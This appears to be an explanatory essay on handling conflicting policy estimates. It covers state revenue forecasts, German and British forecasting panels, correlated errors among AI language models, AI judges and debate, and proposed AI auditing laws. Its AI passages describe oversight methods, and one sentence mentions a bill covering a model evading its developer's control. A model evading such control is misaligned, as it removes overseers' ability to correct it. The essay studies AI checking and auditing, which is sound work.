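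Modelers estimated the effects of a proposal to replace the individual and corporate income taxes with a tax on consumption. Most of their results showed an average GDP gain of between 0.7 and 4.7 percent over the first five years, but the full range ran from a loss of 4.2 percent to a gain of 16.4 percent. The modelers had already removed differences in the baseline and the proposal, so the gap of more than 20 percentage points came from the models and the people who ran them.

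The mean would have been a poor summary of such results. Suppose eight models had estimated the gain at 2.7 percent, the middle of the main cluster, and the ninth had estimated it at 16.4 percent. The mean would be 4.2 percent, which none of the models produced. The median, the middle result when all nine are in order, would be 2.7 percent.

According to testimony by the Joint Committee on Taxation (2002), all of the models projected that a consumption tax would eventually produce higher growth. Their projections differed on the size and timing of the increase.

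Some of the causes were familiar, such as how strongly people and companies respond to taxes and how easily capital moves between countries. Others were less obvious but just as important. Each modeler had simplified the complicated tax code differently, so the models differed on how much the reform would change after-tax wages and investment returns, even before accounting for how people would respond. Some results also depended on features that the modelers had chosen mainly to make the equations easier to solve.

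One participant, the forecasting firm DRI/McGraw-Hill (1997), traced much of the disagreement to wage bargaining and the Federal Reserve. Suppose a value-added tax replaces the income tax. Companies now pay more tax and workers pay less, so companies have to raise prices or cut wages. In many of the models, workers promptly accept lower pre-tax pay because they no longer pay income tax, but in DRI's model they mostly don't. As a result, prices rise, interest rates follow, and the economy shrinks before it benefits from the extra investment. DRI projected that wholesale prices would rise by 25 percent within five years if the Federal Reserve tolerated the increase.

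DRI was defending its own kind of model, which relied on historical data, and no country had tried a closely similar reform. Still, DRI's explanation gave Congress more useful questions than which of nine models to trust. Members could ask whether workers were likely to accept pay cuts, and whether the government could introduce the tax without requiring those cuts.

JCT also asked every modeler to run a version in which the Federal Reserve pushed unemployment back toward normal after 2000. Using the same assumption in every model is a good way to test how much of a disagreement depends on it. In DRI's model, the Federal Reserve needed exceptionally low short-term interest rates to offset the initial recession.

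The modeling experiment didn't produce an agreed model. In 2001, the chairman of the House tax-writing committee had the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) assemble a panel of 23 economists, who disagreed substantially about what type of model JCT should use. JCT decided to keep several, and it later repeated part of the experiment with its own staff. JCT's *Exploring Issues in the Development of Macroeconomic Models* (2006) describes multiple simulations of a 10 percent cut in individual income tax rates, and the results again depended heavily on modeling decisions.

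The method is too slow for a bill close to a vote. In the 1996 exercise, each change to a proposal took weeks of new work. The method suits ideas that come up year after year, such as a cut in income tax rates, because Congress could have the comparison ready before anyone drafts a bill.

### Consensus forecasts in the states

A budget needs a single revenue figure, so many state governments have officials from both branches agree on one forecast. In about two thirds of states, according to Boyd and Dadayan's survey, the participants agree on a single forecast, and in most of those states both the governor and the legislature have to use it. Connecticut's officials agree on a forecast three times a year. The governor must use the January forecast for the proposed budget, and the legislature must use the April forecast for the budget it adopts. In Nevada, a panel of five private-sector experts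 makes the forecast.

The evidence that consensus forecasting improves accuracy is weak. Boyd and Dadayan compared forecasts from 1987 to 2007 and found a median error of 3.4 percent in states that used it and 3.5 percent in the others. After adjusting for how hard each state's revenue was to predict, using the error a simple formula would have made, they still found no statistically significant relationship between consensus forecasting and accuracy.

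*Revenue Forecasting Practices* (Franklin 2017) compared the states again for fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The last column below leaves out Alaska and Wyoming, whose errors of more than 30 percent distort the averages.

| Who makes the forecast | States | Median error | Mean error | Mean without Alaska and Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus group | 28 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Executive and legislature separately | 13 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
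| Executive alone | 9 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 4.1% |

States where the two branches forecast separately did at least as well as the consensus states. The executive-only states did worse, but there are only nine of them, and one is North Dakota, which depends on oil and gas. Three years of data can't separate the effect of the process from that of the state's economy.

These results don't necessarily contradict the strong evidence for combining forecasts, or Bretschneider's finding that states did best when they formally combined competing forecasts, because a consensus meeting is different from an average. An average uses every forecast, while in a meeting the most senior or stubborn person may win, or everyone may start from the same draft.

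The size of the group may matter too. Boyd and Dadayan describe a later study of 25 consensus groups, in which Krause and Douglas found that a mix of political and institutional backgrounds slightly improved accuracy in groups of three or four. In larger groups, more diversity made forecasts worse, which Krause and Douglas attribute to the difficulty of coordinating so many kinds of expertise.

Meetings also take time. Boyd and Dadayan found that every ten weeks between a forecast and the start of the fiscal year added about half a percentage point to the error. A group that spends ten extra weeks arguing could easily lose more accuracy than it gains.

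Consensus may be more valuable for getting people to accept a forecast than for making it accurate. Mikesell and Ross (2014), in *State Revenue Forecasts and Political Acceptance*, argue that a forecast's accuracy is irrelevant if politicians ignore it. Some researchers want states to use a simple formula, such as assuming that revenue will equal last year's, because nobody can manipulate it and complicated models often do no better. Mikesell and Ross reply that politicians could easily reject a formula in a recession, because its errors would be large and obvious and no official would need to defend it to protect their own reputation.

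Their example is Indiana, where a deliberately political process produces the forecast. Politicians kept using the forecast for several decades, including through the recession that began in 2007, and it was more accurate than the simple formulas would have been. Mikesell has served on Indiana's forecasting committee since the mid-1970s, so he knows the process well but isn't a neutral judge of it. One state's success also isn't enough to show that politicians accepted the forecast because it was reached by consensus.

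Franklin followed the forecast through the budget process in five states and found that both branches used it without visible dispute, including in Georgia, where the governor's office makes the forecast alone. A binding rule or a calm economy may be enough to prevent a fight, even without a joint forecast.

Politicians may also accept a number because it is convenient. Franklin reports that Georgia appeared to set its estimates too low to rebuild its reserves. Virginia, which has a consensus process, used an inaccurate forecast to gain access to $705 million from its rainy day fund. Agreement between the two branches protects each from being misled by the other, but it does little for outsiders if both prefer the same wrong number.

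### Recorded dissent in Germany

Germany's leading economic research institutes have written a joint forecast for the government since 1950, now twice a year. Each institute brings its own growth forecast, and the group spends about two and a half weeks merging them into one consistent set of figures. The autumn 2025 edition predicted growth of 0.2 percent for that year, according to IHS's *Joint Economic Forecast Fall 2025* (2025). An institute that disagrees with the majority can record its dissent in the text or a footnote.

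Ngo, Potrafke and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology and Dissent among Economists*, found 133 dissents in 129 reports published from 1950 to 2014, counting a dissent by two institutes twice. The German Institute for Economic Research in Berlin, known as DIW, made 63 of them. DIW had a reputation for favoring government spending to support demand, and its dissents mostly matched it.

Most of the dissents were about policy recommendations, and only a few about the forecasts. The institutes could apparently agree on how fast the economy would grow while disagreeing about what the government should do. That is encouraging for anyone who wants rival estimators to produce a joint number, although growth over the next year or two is much easier to forecast than the effect of debt over thirty years. Agreement may also come from compromise, since an institute that expects growth of 1.2 percent has little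 reason to write a formal dissent from a forecast of 1.0 percent.

A recorded dissent is more informative when it is unexpected. In *Minority positions in the German Council of Economic Experts*, Potrafke studied another German advisory body from 1971 to 2011 and found that trade union nominees were about 70 percentage points more likely than other members to vote against the majority. A minister who knows this learns little when a union nominee dissents again, but would learn a lot if the nominee agreed with everyone else or if a member who rarely dissents objected.

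The joint forecast has a reasonable record. *Zur Qualität von Konjunkturprognosen für Westdeutschland 1976-1994*, a study of West German forecasts, found that the joint forecast and two others had clearly smaller errors than naive forecasts. It also found a systematic pattern in the errors during downturns. Merging forecasts can't correct such a pattern if the institutes all make the same mistake. According to Ngo and colleagues, nobody has established whether the dissenting forecasts were better than the majority's.

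The German government isn't bound by the joint forecast, but it has to explain any large departure from it. Holtemöller (2023), in *Die Gemeinschaftsdiagnose*, describes the forecast as a reference for the government's economic projections, which feed into Germany's official tax estimates. An evaluation on the joint forecast's website (Gemeinschaftsdiagnose, 2026) compares the government's projections for 2021 to 2024 with those of the institutes. The joint forecast therefore informs the official one and also helps outsiders check it.

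Dissent may have become riskier for the institutes. Since 2007 they have had to compete for three-year contracts from the economics ministry, which asks for results that all participants support. DIW, the most frequent dissenter, was out of the group from autumn 2007 until spring 2013. Ngo and colleagues, who worked at one of the competing institutes, can't rule out that dissent affected who won the contracts, though they don't claim that the ministry punished DIW. A government that wants honest disagreement would do better to let someone else choose the participants.

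### Britain's seven forecasters

Britain tried keeping conflicting forecasts separate. After the pound fell out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992, the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, appointed a Panel of Independent Forecasters, whom the press called the "seven wise men". Its members ranged from monetarists such as Tim Congdon and Patrick Minford to Wynne Godley, a Keynesian. The panel lasted until 1997, and its reports set out the members' individual forecasts and discussed why they differed.

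This approach avoids the pressure to compromise, and a reader can see which economic theory leads to which forecast. But the members never had to settle anything, and the Treasury continued to make its own forecast, so it is hard to tell whether the panel changed any decision.

### Does a range let politicians choose their favorite number?

The main objection to publishing several estimates is that politicians will quote whichever one they like. Fox Business reported that in 2025 White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt cited the Council of Economic Advisers' projections as an alternative to CBO's. With a single official estimate, everyone at least has to argue about the same figure.

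State revenue forecasts provide some evidence for this worry. Mikesell and Ross explain that revenue forecasters usually work with a range, even if they don't publish it, and tend to endorse the low end because a shortfall would bring more criticism than a surplus. Boyd and Dadayan found that states were more likely to underestimate a tax when it was especially hard to predict. A simple formula that Boyd and Dadayan applied to the same taxes showed no such tendency, so the bias probably came from the forecasters, who had more room to be cautious when the range was wide.

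But those forecasters published a single number, and someone still chose a convenient point in the range, out of public view. Hiding the range doesn't prevent cherry-picking if the person who picks the official figure has something to gain. It may even make the choice harder to notice, since a legislator who sees only the low figure can't ask about the high one.

A single number also suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Treasury's *Summary of Dynamic Analysis of Tax Reform Options* (2006) used variants of three growth models because the department's economists were uncertain how people and companies would respond to a tax reform. Some of the estimates showed output rising by as much as 6 percent in the long run. A member of Congress who saw only that figure could not have known how much it depended on the choice of model. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told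 Fox Business that Congress should look at both conventional and dynamic scores and that "a range of estimates" is important.

Congress needs one number for its budget rules, because they test whether a bill exceeds a limit. It could keep the official score for that purpose and publish a range for members who are deciding how to vote. CRFB takes a similar position on economic feedback. It would rather lawmakers didn't count on growth to pay for a bill, but says that if they do, they should use the official scorekeepers' estimates.

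A range is also harder to misuse if the report states the assumption behind each end. A politician can easily shorten "$3 trillion to $5 trillion" to "$3 trillion". The report could instead say that the bill costs $3 trillion if its tax breaks expire and $5 trillion if Congress renews them. A determined politician could still quote only the lower figure, but opponents and journalists would know to ask whether the tax breaks will really expire.

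### What can a non-expert do?

Someone who can't run the models can still learn a lot from conflicting estimates. Suppose a state is considering a child-care subsidy. One estimator says it will cost $2 billion, and another says $5 billion.

1. **Make sure the estimates answer the same question.** The first estimate covers five years and the second covers ten. If the yearly cost is steady, the first becomes $4 billion over ten years, and two thirds of the gap disappears.
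2. **Find the assumption behind the remaining gap.** The first estimator expects 60 percent of eligible families to sign up, and the second expects 75 percent. Raising the first figure to 75 percent would increase the cost from $4 billion to $5 billion, so enrollment explains the rest of the disagreement.
3. **Check whether the decision depends on it.** If the state has set aside $6 billion, it can afford the program under either estimate. If it has only $4.5 billion, the money runs out once enrollment passes 67.5 percent, so officials should look at enrollment in similar programs elsewhere.

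Real estimates are rarely this simple, and a non-expert may need the estimators' help with the second step. It is usually best to ask each estimator to rerun its model with the other's assumption, as JCT did with the Federal Reserve. If the gap closes, the officials know which assumption to investigate. Otherwise, something else is causing the difference.

The third step should also cover values somewhat outside the published range, because the estimators may share a mistake. Every major forecast made in 2010 of 2016 enrollment in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces was far too high. An official who tested a plan only against the lowest and highest of those forecasts would not have tested it against enrollment as low as the actual figure.

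When the decision depends on the disputed assumption and nobody can resolve the dispute in time, lawmakers can write a law that adjusts to the outcome. In the child-care example, they could limit enrollment or require a new vote once spending reaches $4.5 billion.

CRFB proposed a similar mechanism, which it called a revenue stabilizer, for the 2025 tax bill. Income tax brackets normally rise with inflation. Under CRFB's proposal, they would rise with the growth of GDP in current dollars, minus the real growth that forecasters had expected. Suppose forecasters expect real growth of 1.8 percent and inflation is 2 percent. If the forecast is right, GDP in current dollars grows by about 3.8 percent and the brackets rise by 2 percent, as they would now. If real growth is only 0.8 percent, the brackets rise by 1 percent, so more income falls into higher brackets and the government recovers some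 of the missing revenue. Congress could pass the bill without knowing whose growth forecast was right, but taxpayers would lose part of their protection against inflation whenever the economy grew more slowly than forecast.

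## Can several AI systems check one another's advice?

Suppose a state official asks an AI system whether a planned child-care subsidy will fit within a $4.5 billion budget. The answer is yes, and two systems from other companies agree. How much their agreement should reassure the official depends on how often the systems make the same mistakes.

As with the two credit rating agencies, if each system is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the second system catches 80 percent of the first system's mistakes. When the two agree on a yes-or-no question, there is only a 6 percent chance that both are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second system catches just 40 percent of the first's mistakes, and the chance that two agreeing systems are both wrong rises to 14 percent. That is still lower than the 20 percent chance that a single system is wrong,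 but the improvement is smaller than the official might think.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Most AI advice comes from language models, programs that learn to write by processing large amounts of text. Researchers usually compare them on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement is misleading.

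Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one public collection of test results, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Errors also correlated strongly when 20 models rated how well job applicants suited a position.

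Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An official who chose them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from the second.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions but subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

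*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).*

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so the expected agreement is 82 percent. If they agree on 91 percent, their similarity is the agreement above the expected level, 0.09, divided by the most it could be, 0.18, which gives 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

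### Do better models err more alike?

Both teams found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this pattern when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. In the 71-model collection, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. In their larger collection, however, the developer and the model's basic design mattered more than accuracy. Advice from each company's best model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

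Differences in question difficulty could produce some of this similarity. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is right on 70 percent of all questions, so the expected match rate under the formula is 58 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they will match on about 70 percent of questions, which gives a similarity of 0.3.

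In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two collections, using the models' own results to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. With these estimates taken into account, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study.)

But this adjustment can hide real similarity. If every model gets a question wrong because they all learned from the same mistaken source, the calculation treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost nothing in common. The similarity appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies. They couldn't tell which explanation was right for the OpenAI models alone. In the larger collection, the similarity followed the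 models' origins, and they concluded that some of it was real.

Two models that fail on the same questions are a poor check on each other whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether an official gets a warning. Models may give different wrong answers to a hard question, which would show the official that at least one is wrong, but models that learned the same misconception will agree.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured the errors that pairs of models shared, allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. They also used a file-compression program to measure how alike the models' writing was. On a scale where zero means no more shared errors than chance, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs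 that wrote least alike. Some of this excess may reflect difficulty, because their baseline doesn't allow for questions that are hard for every model.

### What is a panel of models worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6.

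Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed rather than by the models' own mistakes. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, or 14 percent with finer categories. Hard questions are therefore less likely to account for most of the shared errors, although a sentence that is easy for people may still be hard for models.

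All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time when at least one model disagreed. Disagreement among the models is therefore a good reason to investigate, though unanimous answers are still worth checking.

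Other tasks produce similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, which resemble budget scores more closely than multiple-choice questions do. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images.

| Study | Models | Correlation between errors | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 9 models are worth 2.2 |
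| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models | 0.59 between different models | 30 estimates are worth 1.7 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across them | 17 models are worth 2.9 |

(The studies calculate these equivalents in different ways, so small differences between them mean little.)

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best model was right 91 percent of the time. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The comparison favors the single model a little, because an official rarely knows in advance which model will be best.

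### Why are the models so similar?

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods. They also sometimes train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that attributes hidden similarities between model families to all three causes.

The later stages of training, which turn a model into a helpful assistant, may also reduce variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick one answer from many equally good ones. On one prompt, 95 percent of the answers were "oak." The heavily trained assistants from major companies gave the most conventional answers, and lightly trained models varied more. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but the latest generation of Claude reversed the trend. Because these were free choices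 rather than mistakes, the results show only that similarity doesn't have to increase with every new model.

Similarity also causes a problem when one model judges another's answer, because a judge without an answer key tends to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, often most for models from the judge's own company.

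Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models. Even after they adjusted for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Meta model 67 percent correct, although the Meta model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. They could not establish that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

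Detailed marking instructions don't fully stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. According to *Three Ceilings*, Pombal and colleagues found this bias in 2026 even when judges marked against objective criteria. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Pooled forecasts

Forecasting provides the best evidence that combining models can help. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues pooled predictions from twelve models over a three-month tournament. The pool's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

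*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that averaging AI forecasts reduced error sharply as their number rose from one to five, and modestly from five to fifteen. The averaging formula predicts this pattern when part of the error is random and the rest is shared. An additional AI agent that investigated disagreements between the forecasts did substantially better than the plain average, so asking why two forecasts differ can be more useful than averaging them.

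Spiro (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure probably exaggerates the models' similarity. Spiro defined an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Two forecasters who gave every event a probability of about 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be about 50 points too low whenever an event happened and about 50 points too high whenever it didn't.

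The direction of the errors is more convincing evidence of a shared problem. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would have left a bias of about 11 points. These models are now old and were given only a question and a short background description, so current systems that can search for evidence may do better.

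Pooling can fail in forecasting too. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models and a group of people predicted how new ventures would perform. Every combination the researchers tried did worse than the best single model, including one that paired that model with the best human forecaster.

Which AI systems take part seems to matter more than how many. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more to a pool of forecasts than a stronger one that repeats what the pool already contains. It also reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

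### Two AI advocates before a judge

An official could have two systems argue opposite sides instead of asking several systems for their answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called AI debate, in 2018. They hoped that a person or a weaker model could supervise stronger systems by judging their arguments.

Debate has one clear advantage over voting. If two models would give the same wrong answer, a vote will confirm it, but a debate requires one of them to argue for the alternative. Even when the models have no real interest in the outcome, this creates the opposition that Milgrom and Roberts showed can protect a naive decision-maker.

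*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested the method on people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after a debate, but fell by 1.3 percent after they consulted a single AI adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves.

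Later results suggest that an AI judge is less dependable than those figures imply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges thought before the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges improved, but the results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent in one setting and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent. GPT-5.2's gain only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance and Claude Sonnet 4's drop just misses it, so neither result is strong evidence about that model.

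On budget questions, debate should work best when one side can point to proof, such as a provision that an estimate ignored. But in a dispute over crowding out, the more persuasive side might win even if it is wrong.

### Tests on taxes and benefits

Household taxes and benefits are unusually well suited to testing AI advice, because a conventional program can calculate the right answer from the law. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models the information needed to complete tax returns and compared their results with those of a tax engine, the kind of program behind commercial filing software. In mid-2025, the best models got fewer than a third of the returns right.

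Models have improved since 2025. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested nine models on tax filing, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on two measures, with 82 and 92 percent. Access to IRS documents raised one of GPT-6 Astra's scores by 7 percentage points. These results are preliminary and come from a different test, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

Strong models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at about five times its average rate. If several strong models are weak on the same deduction, a vote among them won't help, but running the numbers through a tax program will.

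PolicyEngine's test, *PolicyBench*, is closer to the work of budget estimators. Models estimate taxes and benefits, without tools, for households drawn from enhanced Census survey data. PolicyEngine's own rule-based program calculates the reference answers under the 2026 rules. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026) describes an earlier version that covered 14 taxes and programs and 100 households, and compared models working alone with models that could use PolicyEngine's software.

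The reference answers are only as accurate as PolicyEngine, which could also apply a rule incorrectly. But a mistake in a line of code is easier to find and correct than a mistake in a language model. *Law And Order* (2026) tries to combine the strengths of both by having models translate tax forms into a program, which then calculates the return. An expert can inspect the program once and then use it for thousands of households. The paper tests seven models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on the 51 returns from *TaxCalcBench*.

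Advice about benefits is harder to check this way because people ask vague questions and rules change often. In June 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* correctly answered 72 percent of questions about food assistance. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores no longer distinguished between models.

None of these tests covers the hardest part of estimating a bill's cost, which is predicting how people will respond to it. A tax program can confirm how much a higher top rate would raise if nobody changed their behavior, but not how much less income people would report, because that depends on their choices rather than on tax law.

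### Which checks add independence?

Using a model from a different family adds some independence, but often not much. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family shared just as many errors with the model it was checking as one from the same family. The auditor helped most when its errors were least like that model's, improving accuracy by 10 percentage points in the best case and 3 in the worst. The study compared only six arrangements, but an agency could easily test several models on past questions with known answers and choose the ones that make different mistakes, whatever company they come from.

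Checking with a different method usually adds more than asking another language model. For the child-care subsidy, a microsimulation model could apply the eligibility rules to survey records and count the families who qualify. It wouldn't repeat a language model's mistake about the rules unless someone had used the same language model to write the simulation.

Different data help with questions the official can't answer from the rules, such as how many eligible families will sign up. If three AI systems all rely on the same think tank's forecast, the official still has only one forecast. Enrollment records from another state would be a better check, even if the official used the same AI system to analyze them.

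Human experts can also make the checks more independent. On Spiro's forecasting questions, the average squared error of a community of experienced forecasters was about half that of the best model. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the panel of models, but that comparison favors people because the majority opinion of the same group of people defined the right answers. People may also notice different things than models do. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with one another about which sentences in a text mattered several times more than they agreed with human readers.

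Experts lose some of that independence if they ask an AI system before forming their own view. Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasters after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. An agency can easily reduce this risk by asking experts for their answers before showing them the AI system's.

Experts can't check every answer, so an agency has to decide which ones to send them. Answers on which the models disagree are obvious candidates, but some unanimous answers need checking too. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes estimating when models are likely to agree on a false claim and checking those cases against outside evidence. An agency could also check a random sample of unanimous answers, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

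## Should AI advice be certified by one body or checked by several?

A government that wants assurance about AI advice could ask for certification of an AI system's developer, the system itself, or a particular answer. A company with careful safety procedures can still sell a system that misreads tax law. Even a system that answers 95 percent of test questions correctly can be wrong about the question an official asks.

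American laws and bills on AI auditing mostly concern developers and their systems. None of those described here would have anyone check whether a particular answer is right. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, deals mainly with catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only a few ways a model could do this, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. Bad advice about a tariff could cost a government far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the definition.

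The bills are still useful as models, because anyone who sets up a system for checking advice also has to decide who picks the checker, who pays and who reviews the checker's work.

### Private regulators that compete for business

Most current proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to verify whether AI developers meet safety requirements. The idea owes a lot to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets". According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay that criticizes such plans, Hadfield's plan requires developers to pay private regulators for oversight, and the government licenses those regulators and holds them accountable for safety.

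Suppose a government decides that an AI model should refuse at least 9,999 of every 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. In a regulatory market, the government would set that target and let private regulators choose how to meet it. One might test each new model for a month before release, and another might monitor how people use it. Developers would look for the regulator that met the target at the lowest cost, and a regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its license. Supporters prefer this to detailed government rules because AI companies understand their systems better than legislators do, and fixed rules soon go out of date.

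Dean Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision and has proposed a version in which developers volunteer and get protection from some lawsuits in return. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, turned his version into model legislation. In spring 2026, Connecticut created a pilot program that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

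### What California enacted

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

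Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any company. The agency can suspend or drop an IVO for misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor work, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the IVO's audits.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have made an auditor's approval much more valuable. If an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. (The Institute for Law and AI's essay describes SB 813 as having failed, which is true of this legal protection but not of the bill.)

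The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell audits of whether a company has the controls that state law requires. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must not review their own work or assign people who worked on the same subject for the company in the past 12 months. The company may pay the auditor a reasonable amount. The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either to publish it.

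Legislators also weakened the rule on changing jobs. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, groups an Illinois law, SB 315, with transparency laws in California and New York, which make developers publish a safety framework and explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Fathom complains that disclosure leaves developers "grading their own homework".

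### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire licensed IVOs for audits and assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the IVOs, review their results and discipline them. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to IVOs and large developers. The section that gives CAISI these duties would expire after three years.

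The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, develops this part of the draft. In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an IVO.

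The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send an assessment to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to publish it with sensitive details removed.

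The section on IVOs doesn't require a developer to get a favorable assessment before releasing a model. But an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. An IVO would therefore be somewhere between a checker and a certifier, because its findings could lead to an official decision that someone else makes.

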